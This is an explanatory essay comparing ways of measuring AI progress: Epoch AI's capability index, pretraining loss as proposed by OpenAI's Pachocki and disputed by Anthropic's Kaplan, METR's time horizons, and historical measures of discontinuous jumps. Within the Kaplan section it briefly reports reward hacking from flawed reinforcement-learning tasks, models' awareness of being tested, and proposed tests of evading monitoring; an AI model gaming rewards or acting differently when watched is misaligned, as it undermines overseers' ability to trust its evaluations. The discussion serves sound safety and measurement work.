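The choice of curve affects comparisons between gaps, but the arbitrary zero and unit do not. Ho and colleagues describe the logistic curve as a smooth approximation to a score that rises in a straight line with capability between a floor and a ceiling. The table below compares the logistic curve with a straight line that has the same slope at 50%, on a benchmark with α = 1.

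| Rise in score | Gain on the logistic curve | Gain on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

On the logistic curve, the last ten points represent almost as much progress as the 38 before them, but on the straight line they represent about a quarter as much. Progress over these last two steps therefore appears steady on the logistic curve and appears to slow sharply on the straight line.

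Having many benchmarks helps with this, since a model near the top of one will be in the middle of a harder one. But it helps only if every benchmark follows the same curve once it has been shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, we can't determine the gaps from the scores at all. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, and we replace each capability C by e^C. The models are now at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the two steps are no longer equal, and the second is nearly three times as large as the first. If we also replace the logistic formula by C^α/(C^α + K^α), where C is now the new capability and K is e^D, every predicted score stays the same. Both versions fit the data equally well, and we prefer the one with steady progress only by convention.

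Real benchmarks don't all follow the same curve, since guessing raises the floor of some and errors in the answer key lower the ceiling of others. For WeirdML V2, which has both problems, Epoch AI subtracted the guessing score from each result and divided by the difference between the best possible score and the guessing score. The same correction on MMLU, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, changes GPT-3's score from 43.9% to 28% and GPT-4's from 86.4% to 90%. With α = 1, the gap between the two models grows from 2.1 units to 3.2.

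The gaps between models' scores can also change when the data change. In Ho and colleagues' paper, the step from o1-mini to o1 is 0.12 units and the step from o1 to o3 is 0.23. In a table of frontier models from Epoch AI, the same steps are 6.0 and 4.4 points, so the first is larger. Rescaling can't explain this reversal, because changing the zero point and unit doesn't affect which gap is larger. The entries may use different reasoning settings, and the estimate for o1-mini is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 133 to 138. Both sources rank the three models in the same order.

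The main evidence for the index is that it summarizes benchmark results well. Its rankings broadly match people's experience of the models, and on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average. This is good evidence that models which do well on some tests tend to do well on others, but it isn't evidence that the index's units are equal in size, because the version with e^C would account for exactly the same share of the variation.

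### Benchmarks written for current models

The discrimination parameter, α, improves on averaging raw scores. A benchmark whose questions are mostly of similar difficulty should get a high α, so that a large jump in its score counts for less. But to estimate α well, researchers need models spread across the benchmark's range. Benchmark writers tend to design tests for current models, because a test that all of them pass, or that no model will pass for ten years, attracts little interest.

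Suppose models gain half a unit of capability in a year and the newest benchmark has a true discrimination of 2, so their log-odds on it rise by 1. If researchers estimate its discrimination at 1 because too few older models have taken the test, they will measure the half-unit gain as a full unit. Adding more benchmarks won't cancel this error if benchmark writers in general are moving towards narrower tests of the same skills. Epoch AI's finding that the frontier began to rise faster in April 2024 could reflect this error, since it depends on the size of the gaps between models and not just their order.

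Ho and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the estimates for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so most results lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and the estimated difficulties are probably too high. Epoch AI also advises caution with any ECI estimate from before 2023. The index is most reliable in the middle of its range, but arguments about whether AI has just advanced suddenly are usually about the newest models.

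### A general axis that can tilt

A single number also rests on the assumption that models improve at everything together. Ho and colleagues call this assumption false but useful. They found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI separately analyzed almost the same data and found that two dimensions explained most of the variation. The first was general ability, and the second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

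The mix of tests therefore affects how much progress the index shows. As a rough illustration, the index could be an average of a coding score and a vision score, weighted by how many benchmarks test each. If half the benchmarks test coding, a new model that gains two units in coding and none in vision raises the average by one unit. The same model raises it by 1.5 if researchers have added coding tests until they make up three-quarters of the set. Developers and benchmark writers both follow what is commercially interesting, so new tests are likely to be in the areas where models are improving fastest.

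Ho and colleagues accept that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, lack realism and cover only part of economically useful work. Epoch AI adds that developers can optimise a model for particular tests without improving its general capability. Ho and colleagues reply that anyone can refit the index to a chosen set of benchmarks, or give more weight to the tests they trust, as long as enough models have taken them.

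### An ability that no benchmark in the index tests

Gaining an ability doesn't directly raise a model's score on an index if none of the benchmarks test that ability. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the simulated network Zero Energy would add nothing to its score on an index without that test. The score might still rise, because the training that made the model a better attacker also made it a better programmer. But a reader of the index would see an ordinary gain and couldn't tell from it that the model had also become a better attacker.

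Adding the missing test afterwards doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the existing benchmarks put the old model's capability at 2.5 and the new one's at 2.7. On the added test, the old model scores 2% and the new one 60%, so the log-odds rise by 4.3. The formula can fit both results exactly without changing either capability estimate, by giving the test a difficulty of 2.68 and a discrimination of about 21. The fit then attributes the jump to the benchmark, which appears to cover a very narrow range of capability. The penalty on extreme values would discourage such a high discrimination, but the new result is still only one of many used to estimate the model's capability.

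That treatment is right when a leap comes only from all-or-nothing marking, but sometimes the leap is what people most need to know about. A government agency worried about cyberattacks, for example, would learn more from the two scores on the added test than from a 0.2-unit rise in general capability.

### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Pretraining loss avoids several of these problems. It doesn't depend on a fitted curve, nobody has to choose which skills to test, and it is far from any known limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026). The essay came with loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the figures cover 13 models and were measured on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase that the company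 held out of training.

The table below lists the levels that Pachocki associates with new abilities. The middle column is e^(−loss), the typical probability that a model gave to the right next token, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms.

| Loss | Typical probability | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
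| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (the next window) | about 50% | unknown |

According to Pachocki, pretraining creates most of a model's abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning bring them out. GPT-4 could already make good use of intermediate reasoning steps, which led OpenAI to develop that ability into reasoning models. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki sees this as a reason to track the loss, because people can't write a benchmark for an ability they haven't thought of, and the tests used for GPT-2 are useless for today's models.

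Pachocki also expects AI to contribute more to pretraining research, perhaps leading to rapid advances as soon as 2027. He therefore proposed that developers agree on limits for loss and other measurements, which none of them would go beyond until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not specify a first limit or a date.

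The thresholds in the table resemble those that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and school mathematics, but the evidence for them is weaker. Du's team compared many models trained on the same data, but OpenAI's frontier models also differ in their later training and the products around them, and nearly everything about them has improved over time. The fall in loss may therefore not be the only cause of the mathematical results, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

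### What loss leaves uncertain

Pachocki concedes that a lower loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some tokens in any text are unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 on OpenAI's code removes 44% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but 15% if it is 0.3. So although loss has a fixed unit, equal falls may not represent equal advances. Pachocki expects smaller falls to correspond to larger leaps as models approach the floor.

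Comparing losses between companies is harder still, because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.9 on each, and another splits it into 200 tokens with a loss of 1.1 on each. The second model has the higher loss per token, but its total loss is 220 against the first's 225, so it predicts the file slightly better. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested that companies might report bits per byte instead, which is the total loss divided by ln 2 and by the number of bytes. This gives about 0.325 for the first model and 0.317 for the second.

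Microsoft was also able to compare its model's loss directly with that of an OpenAI model, because OpenAI let it use the same test data and the two companies already divided text in the same way. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, which Suleyman said was in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Testing the two finished models on the same tasks would be useful, since most of the difference between them would have to come from something other than the loss of their base models.

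Even OpenAI's own figures may not be comparable across models. Mowshowitz reports a concern that they don't correct for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how OpenAI split text into tokens. He also says that Toby Ord of Oxford University suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Pachocki warns that code is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

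### Why reinforcement learning breaks the link

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

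| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the AECI rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

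Suppose a pretrained model gets a hard question right 5% of the time when it answers at once and 80% of the time when it works through the question in steps. It has mostly read text in which people state answers without their working, so it works in steps on only 10% of attempts and succeeds on 12.5% overall. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so the model learns to work in steps 95% of the time, and its success rate rises to 76%. The pretraining loss is the same as before because the developer measured it on the base model, before reinforcement learning.

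Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning wouldn't solve the problem. This training rewards success at tasks, not accurate prediction of existing text, so a model can get much better at the tasks while its predictions stay the same or get worse.

The objection depends only on the order of the models, not on the AECI having equal units, and the public benchmarks give the same order. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51, which matches Anthropic's ranking, as does their order for the three Sonnet models. The sizes of the gaps are less certain. The gap between o1 and o3 is 6.5 points on the AECI and 4.4 on Epoch's own index.

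Reinforcement learning was also a significant addition during this period. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that companies made little progress scaling up pretraining and turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph the same way. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so anyone tracking only the loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The loss then fell quickly in 2026.

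### What each measure could limit

Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal, so the two men agree on the basic fact but draw different conclusions from it. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities that pretraining created, the loss still limits what later training can achieve, and a fall in loss is an early warning. But the warning may come very early. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 was already close to o3's, and OpenAI took about two years to get from GPT-4 to o3. Anyone who set a limit on loss would have to guess how much more developers could later get out of the same base model.

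If reinforcement learning also creates abilities, companies could respond to a limit on loss by relying more heavily on it. Kaplan thinks they would, and that this could be more dangerous, because flawed tasks can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers intended. IT之家 reports that he cites an automated measure of misaligned behaviour, which falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models get larger. He adds that larger models are also more aware of being tested, which makes the trend hard to interpret. The models may differ in other ways too, so scores from four models are weak evidence that more pretraining makes a model safer.

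Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could manipulate the loss once it became a target. For example, a developer could leave some code out of pretraining and add it in a stage with another name. The official loss on code would stay high, but the finished model would write code just as well. Pachocki himself says new methods can blur the line between the stages of training.

Developers can also manipulate benchmark indexes by training for the tests. Kaplan would combine an index such as the ECI with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. A company can calculate an index only after training the model. Kaplan would therefore have companies wait before deploying a new frontier model internally to develop its successors, which would give evaluators time to find abilities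 that neither the loss nor the index had revealed.

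## Measuring ability by the length of task a model can finish

Points on a capability index and units of loss mean little to people outside AI research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead measures ability in minutes and hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length means how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the model takes or can keep working.

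### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks, most of them in software. A person needs 1 to 30 seconds for 66 of them, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

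The team then timed people who knew the field but not the particular project, in more than 800 attempts that lasted 2,529 hours in total. METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of the task. Thirteen models released between 2019 and 2025 tried the same tasks, and the team fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here σ is the same logistic curve as in the ECI, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For an 80% chance, β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80%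 horizon of 12 minutes and a 20% chance of finishing a five-hour task.

Unlike Epoch AI, METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, so it can place a task on the scale before any model has tried it. This let it put very old and very new models on one chart. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had one of about 50 minutes. Between the two, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, though Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. They calculated that if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

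### The November 2026 update

To locate the point where a model's curve crosses 50%, METR needs long tasks that the model fails, and it soon had too few of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR had added longer ones in January, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest of these too. Lee reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what METR could measure, roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

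On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 10 in a year, compared with 3.3 if it doubles every seven months.

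The older trend would have predicted much less progress, with the time horizon of frontier models rising from 50 minutes to about five hours in the year and a half between the original study and GPT-6 Astra. A METR researcher noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that even starting from the longer horizon models had reached by the beginning of 2026, the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

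The results were weaker on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

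A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning works best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer within seconds. A developer training a model to choose good research directions might have to wait months to find out whether a choice was good, and even then experts might disagree. However, the length of a task doesn't determine how long it takes to judge the result. A test that runs in a minute can check a week of programming, and it can take a year to find out whether a research idea from one afternoon was good.

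### How far errors in the human times matter

Long tasks also take many hours of human work to time. If METR asked five people to attempt each of 100 tasks that take a working week, they would need about 20,000 hours, eight times as many as in the original study. For some of its longest tasks, METR therefore relies on estimates of how long people would take. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin had already objected in January that the human times came from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

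In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter. METR's method ignores people's failed attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

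An error that scales all task lengths equally would not affect the doubling time, which depends only on ratios. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length would change it. For example, METR may have found more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

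### What the 80% horizon adds

Toby Ord has proposed a simple model in which an AI agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with the task's length. An agent that finishes half of one-hour tasks would finish a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of finishing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), which equals 0.8 when t is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

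METR's published figures for three models are well below that. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives both figures for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both for Opus 4.5. The figures for Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from February 2026. METR later lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model | METR's 80% horizon | Ratio of METR's horizons |
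|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

These models fail more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, given how well they do on long ones. One possible reason is that they notice and repair their mistakes, so they are more likely to finish a long task than a string of short ones that takes as long. Another is that they can't do some kinds of task, however short. If failure is equally likely in every minute, but they can't do 15% of the tasks at every length, the ratio between the two horizons falls from 0.32 to 0.11. We can't determine from the ratio alone which explanation is right.

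The choice of horizon can also change how large an advance appears. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. Someone who wanted to hand over work without checking it would have noticed little difference between the two models, but someone who could easily check the results and discard failures could have tried much longer tasks.

The shape of the curve can also make a model's measured ability fall when the model becomes more reliable on short tasks. The curve has only one steepness, so failures on short tasks flatten all of it, and a flatter curve that still has to fit the successes on long tasks crosses 50% at a longer task length. If we edit the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter.

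### Minutes or doublings

The time horizon is measured in hours of human work. Hours form a ratio scale, with a true zero and a constant unit, while benchmark scores don't. But a model's ability doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to those hours, so the time horizon may not be a ratio scale of ability.

On METR's larger task set, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. If ability is proportional to the horizon, that gain was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Anything that keeps doubling grows this way, because each doubling adds more than all the earlier growth combined. At the current pace, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so on that assumption each such period would bring more progress than all of AI's previous history.

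Critics find this absurd and conclude that ability is closer to the logarithm of the horizon. On that scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings. The rise from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5's 293 minutes is about 13 doublings, so the new step adds about a tenth to the progress since 2019. That is still fast for one release, but believable.

Human performance gives another reason to measure task length on a logarithmic scale. The time a person needs tends to multiply as problems get harder. A mathematics student may answer an easy question in seconds and need weeks for a hard one that a child might never finish, but few people would say the student is a million times better at mathematics than the child. Psychologists who time people on tests find that differences in skill multiply or divide the time. If each equal step in difficulty doubles the time people need, the horizon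 of a model that improves in equal steps will grow exponentially. The share of METR's tasks that models solve fits this account, since it has risen in fairly straight lines, by about six percentage points for each doubling of the horizon.

Plain hours are also useful for estimating savings. An employer who pays by the hour saves twice as much when a model takes over a two-day job as when it takes over a one-day job, whether or not the model is twice as able.

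Taking the logarithm of the horizon doesn't produce an interval scale either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

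### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and none involves working with other people or agents. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 sources of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. The average messiness score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks that took people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones.

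In November 2026 OpenAI released data on work that its researchers had given to agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

As a rough check, we can put these figures on METR's curve, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups. This gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, but these two figures are much less certain because we have to extend the curve far below the lengths we used.

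Success rates varied more by type of work than by month. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* uses broader categories and gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

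The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after raising the figure to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. For Google, which has published a similar chart, he gets about nine minutes. Forecasters often extrapolate time horizons from a model's ECI score, assuming as a rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon. Naam calculates that this method gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his own estimates.

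Naam expected some gap, because METR's testers don't know a project as well as the people who work on it. But he thought this could explain a factor of ten at most, and he finds that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly than the extrapolations did. He leaves out Anthropic because it has published less detail. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the key evidence for METR's finding that its pace had roughly doubled.

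METR's original study suggests a partial reply. METR had also tested agents on changes to its own software, and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make them as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched the time horizons from the main tasks when METR used the contractors' times. OpenAI's researchers are like the maintainers in knowing their code well, so a job that they call 16 minutes might count as two or three hours on METR's scale. METR's chart put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and within the range that familiarity with the code could explain. Most of the remaining gap, up to 33 times, comes from extrapolating beyond METR's measurements.

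A fixed gap also delays the trend without changing its slope. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a 15-fold gap amounts to a delay of 14 months. Kwa and colleagues found that models had improved about as fast on the messier half of their tasks as on the tidier half, though they acknowledged that progress could still be slower on the full range of a software engineer's work.

This reply doesn't explain a growing gap. To explain one, defenders of METR's chart can cite OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and three-quarters of the tasks they get are routine. The recorded success rate is 65%. Later they succeed at 90% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, but researchers now trust them with more hard tasks, and only a quarter of their tasks are routine. The recorded rate falls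 to 52.5%, although the agents have improved at both kinds of task. The recorded rate could also overstate progress if researchers learn which tasks agents tend to fail and keep those for themselves. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

Until someone does that, Naam's case is strong on what agents can do now but weaker on how fast they are improving. A manager who reads METR's chart as a list of jobs that agents can do unsupervised will be badly disappointed. But success on four-to-eight-hour tasks in real work at an AI company nearly tripled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is confined to tests.

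### When the ability is new in kind

Unlike ECI scores, some task lengths mark a change in what a person can hand over to a model. According to Kwa and colleagues, the easiest meaningful step in a real software project takes about ten minutes. A task of about an hour can be a small project that is valuable on its own, and an eight-hour task is a substantial one. A model's horizon may grow from ten minutes to an hour only because it makes fewer mistakes per step, but its user can now ask for a finished script instead of help with one.

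A new ability is much harder to detect when it involves a new subject rather than longer tasks. If only one of 228 tasks requires the ability, a model that acquires it raises its share of solved tasks by 0.4 percentage points. Since a six-point rise corresponds to a doubling of the horizon, this lengthens the horizon by about 5%, far less than the uncertainty in any single estimate. The ability to break into a company's network would lengthen the horizon by the same small amount as the ability to convert an unusual file format, if the two tasks took people equally long.

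The time a person needs for a task also doesn't show how difficult it is for a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could finish many programming tasks that take people 50 minutes, but it failed almost all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which people often solve in a few minutes. Later models learned to solve such puzzles long after the best models could finish other tasks of that length. Some problems have no human time because nobody has solved them. METR uses a rule of thumb for tasks that all its testers failed, but no such rule gives a useful number of hours for a discovery like general relativity.

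The evaluation-design task in METR's update is a good example of what to record separately from the time horizon. If a model designed even one evaluation good enough for METR's staff to use, it would have done something no model in the November tests did. Its time horizon might not change, because designing a good evaluation may take a person no longer than designing a useless one.

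## How to tell whether a single advance was unusually large

Points on an index, units of loss and doublings of a time horizon have no common unit, so we can't directly compare a rise on one with a rise on another. We can convert each into time, though, by asking how long the same advance would have taken at the earlier pace. The size of a jump is then

jump = (observed level − level predicted by the earlier trend) ÷ earlier yearly rate

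Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a new model scores 10 points above the trend for its release date. Dividing 10 by 15 gives two-thirds of a year, so the model arrived eight months ahead of the trend.

Suppose a new model scores 10 points above trend on an index that rises by 1.25 points a month, which puts it eight months ahead. If the previous model was on trend and came out two months earlier, the new model gained 12.5 points, or ten months of progress in two. People quote both kinds of figure, and the larger one includes the two months of progress that everybody expected.

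If a quantity grows exponentially, the size of an advance can be measured in doublings. For example, if the time horizon usually doubles every six months, and a model reaches four hours when the trend predicted two, the model is one doubling, or six months, ahead of the trend.

### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts used this measure to find out how often technologies leap ahead of their trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. In its worked example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

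AI Impacts counted discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called those of at least 100 years large. It found that 63 events had produced 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Many departed from trends that were too sparse or erratic to extrapolate with confidence. AI Impacts therefore also judged whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

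| Event | What it advanced | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
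| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some famous advances were not large jumps ahead of the earlier trend. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the chart.

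Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how gradual improvement can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of record-breaking liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not make the crossing until 1919, when their range reached some 1,600 miles, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners.

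AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so the share in which it found a large, robust one, about a third, is at best an upper limit on how common such jumps are in technology generally. The ten-year and hundred-year thresholds are useless for judging AI releases. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 140 points. The whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 36 points. In AI, it makes more sense to ask whether a jump is large compared with the errors in the scores and with how far earlier models were from the trend.

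### How a jump can look larger than it is

The earlier trend depends on which models we use to draw it. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on Epoch AI's index in September 2024, twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frontier had risen by about 3 points a year, and at that rate o1-mini was two years early. Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning, which also uses models released after o1-mini, is 6 points a year, which would make o1-mini about ten and a half months early. We can defend either figure, because the first uses only what people knew at the time and the second uses more data.

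The shape of the trend can matter even more. AI Impacts normally assumes that progress is linear or exponential, which makes the *Great Eastern* about 400 years early. But it estimated the earlier trend from the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, and that had been following something closer to a hyperbola. A hyperbola of this kind rises to infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. In reality, growth stopped, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

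Changing an index's zero or unit doesn't affect the size of a jump, because both cancel in the formula, but stretching one part of the scale more than another does, and so does changing what the scale measures. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was an enormous advance for short messages, but a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

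Errors in the scores cause errors in the estimated size of a jump. The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, which makes it anywhere from 3 to 13 months early on the trend of 6 points a year. Later models improved faster, so the same error corresponds to less time, but the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, is still 6 points wide, or five months of progress at the usual rate.

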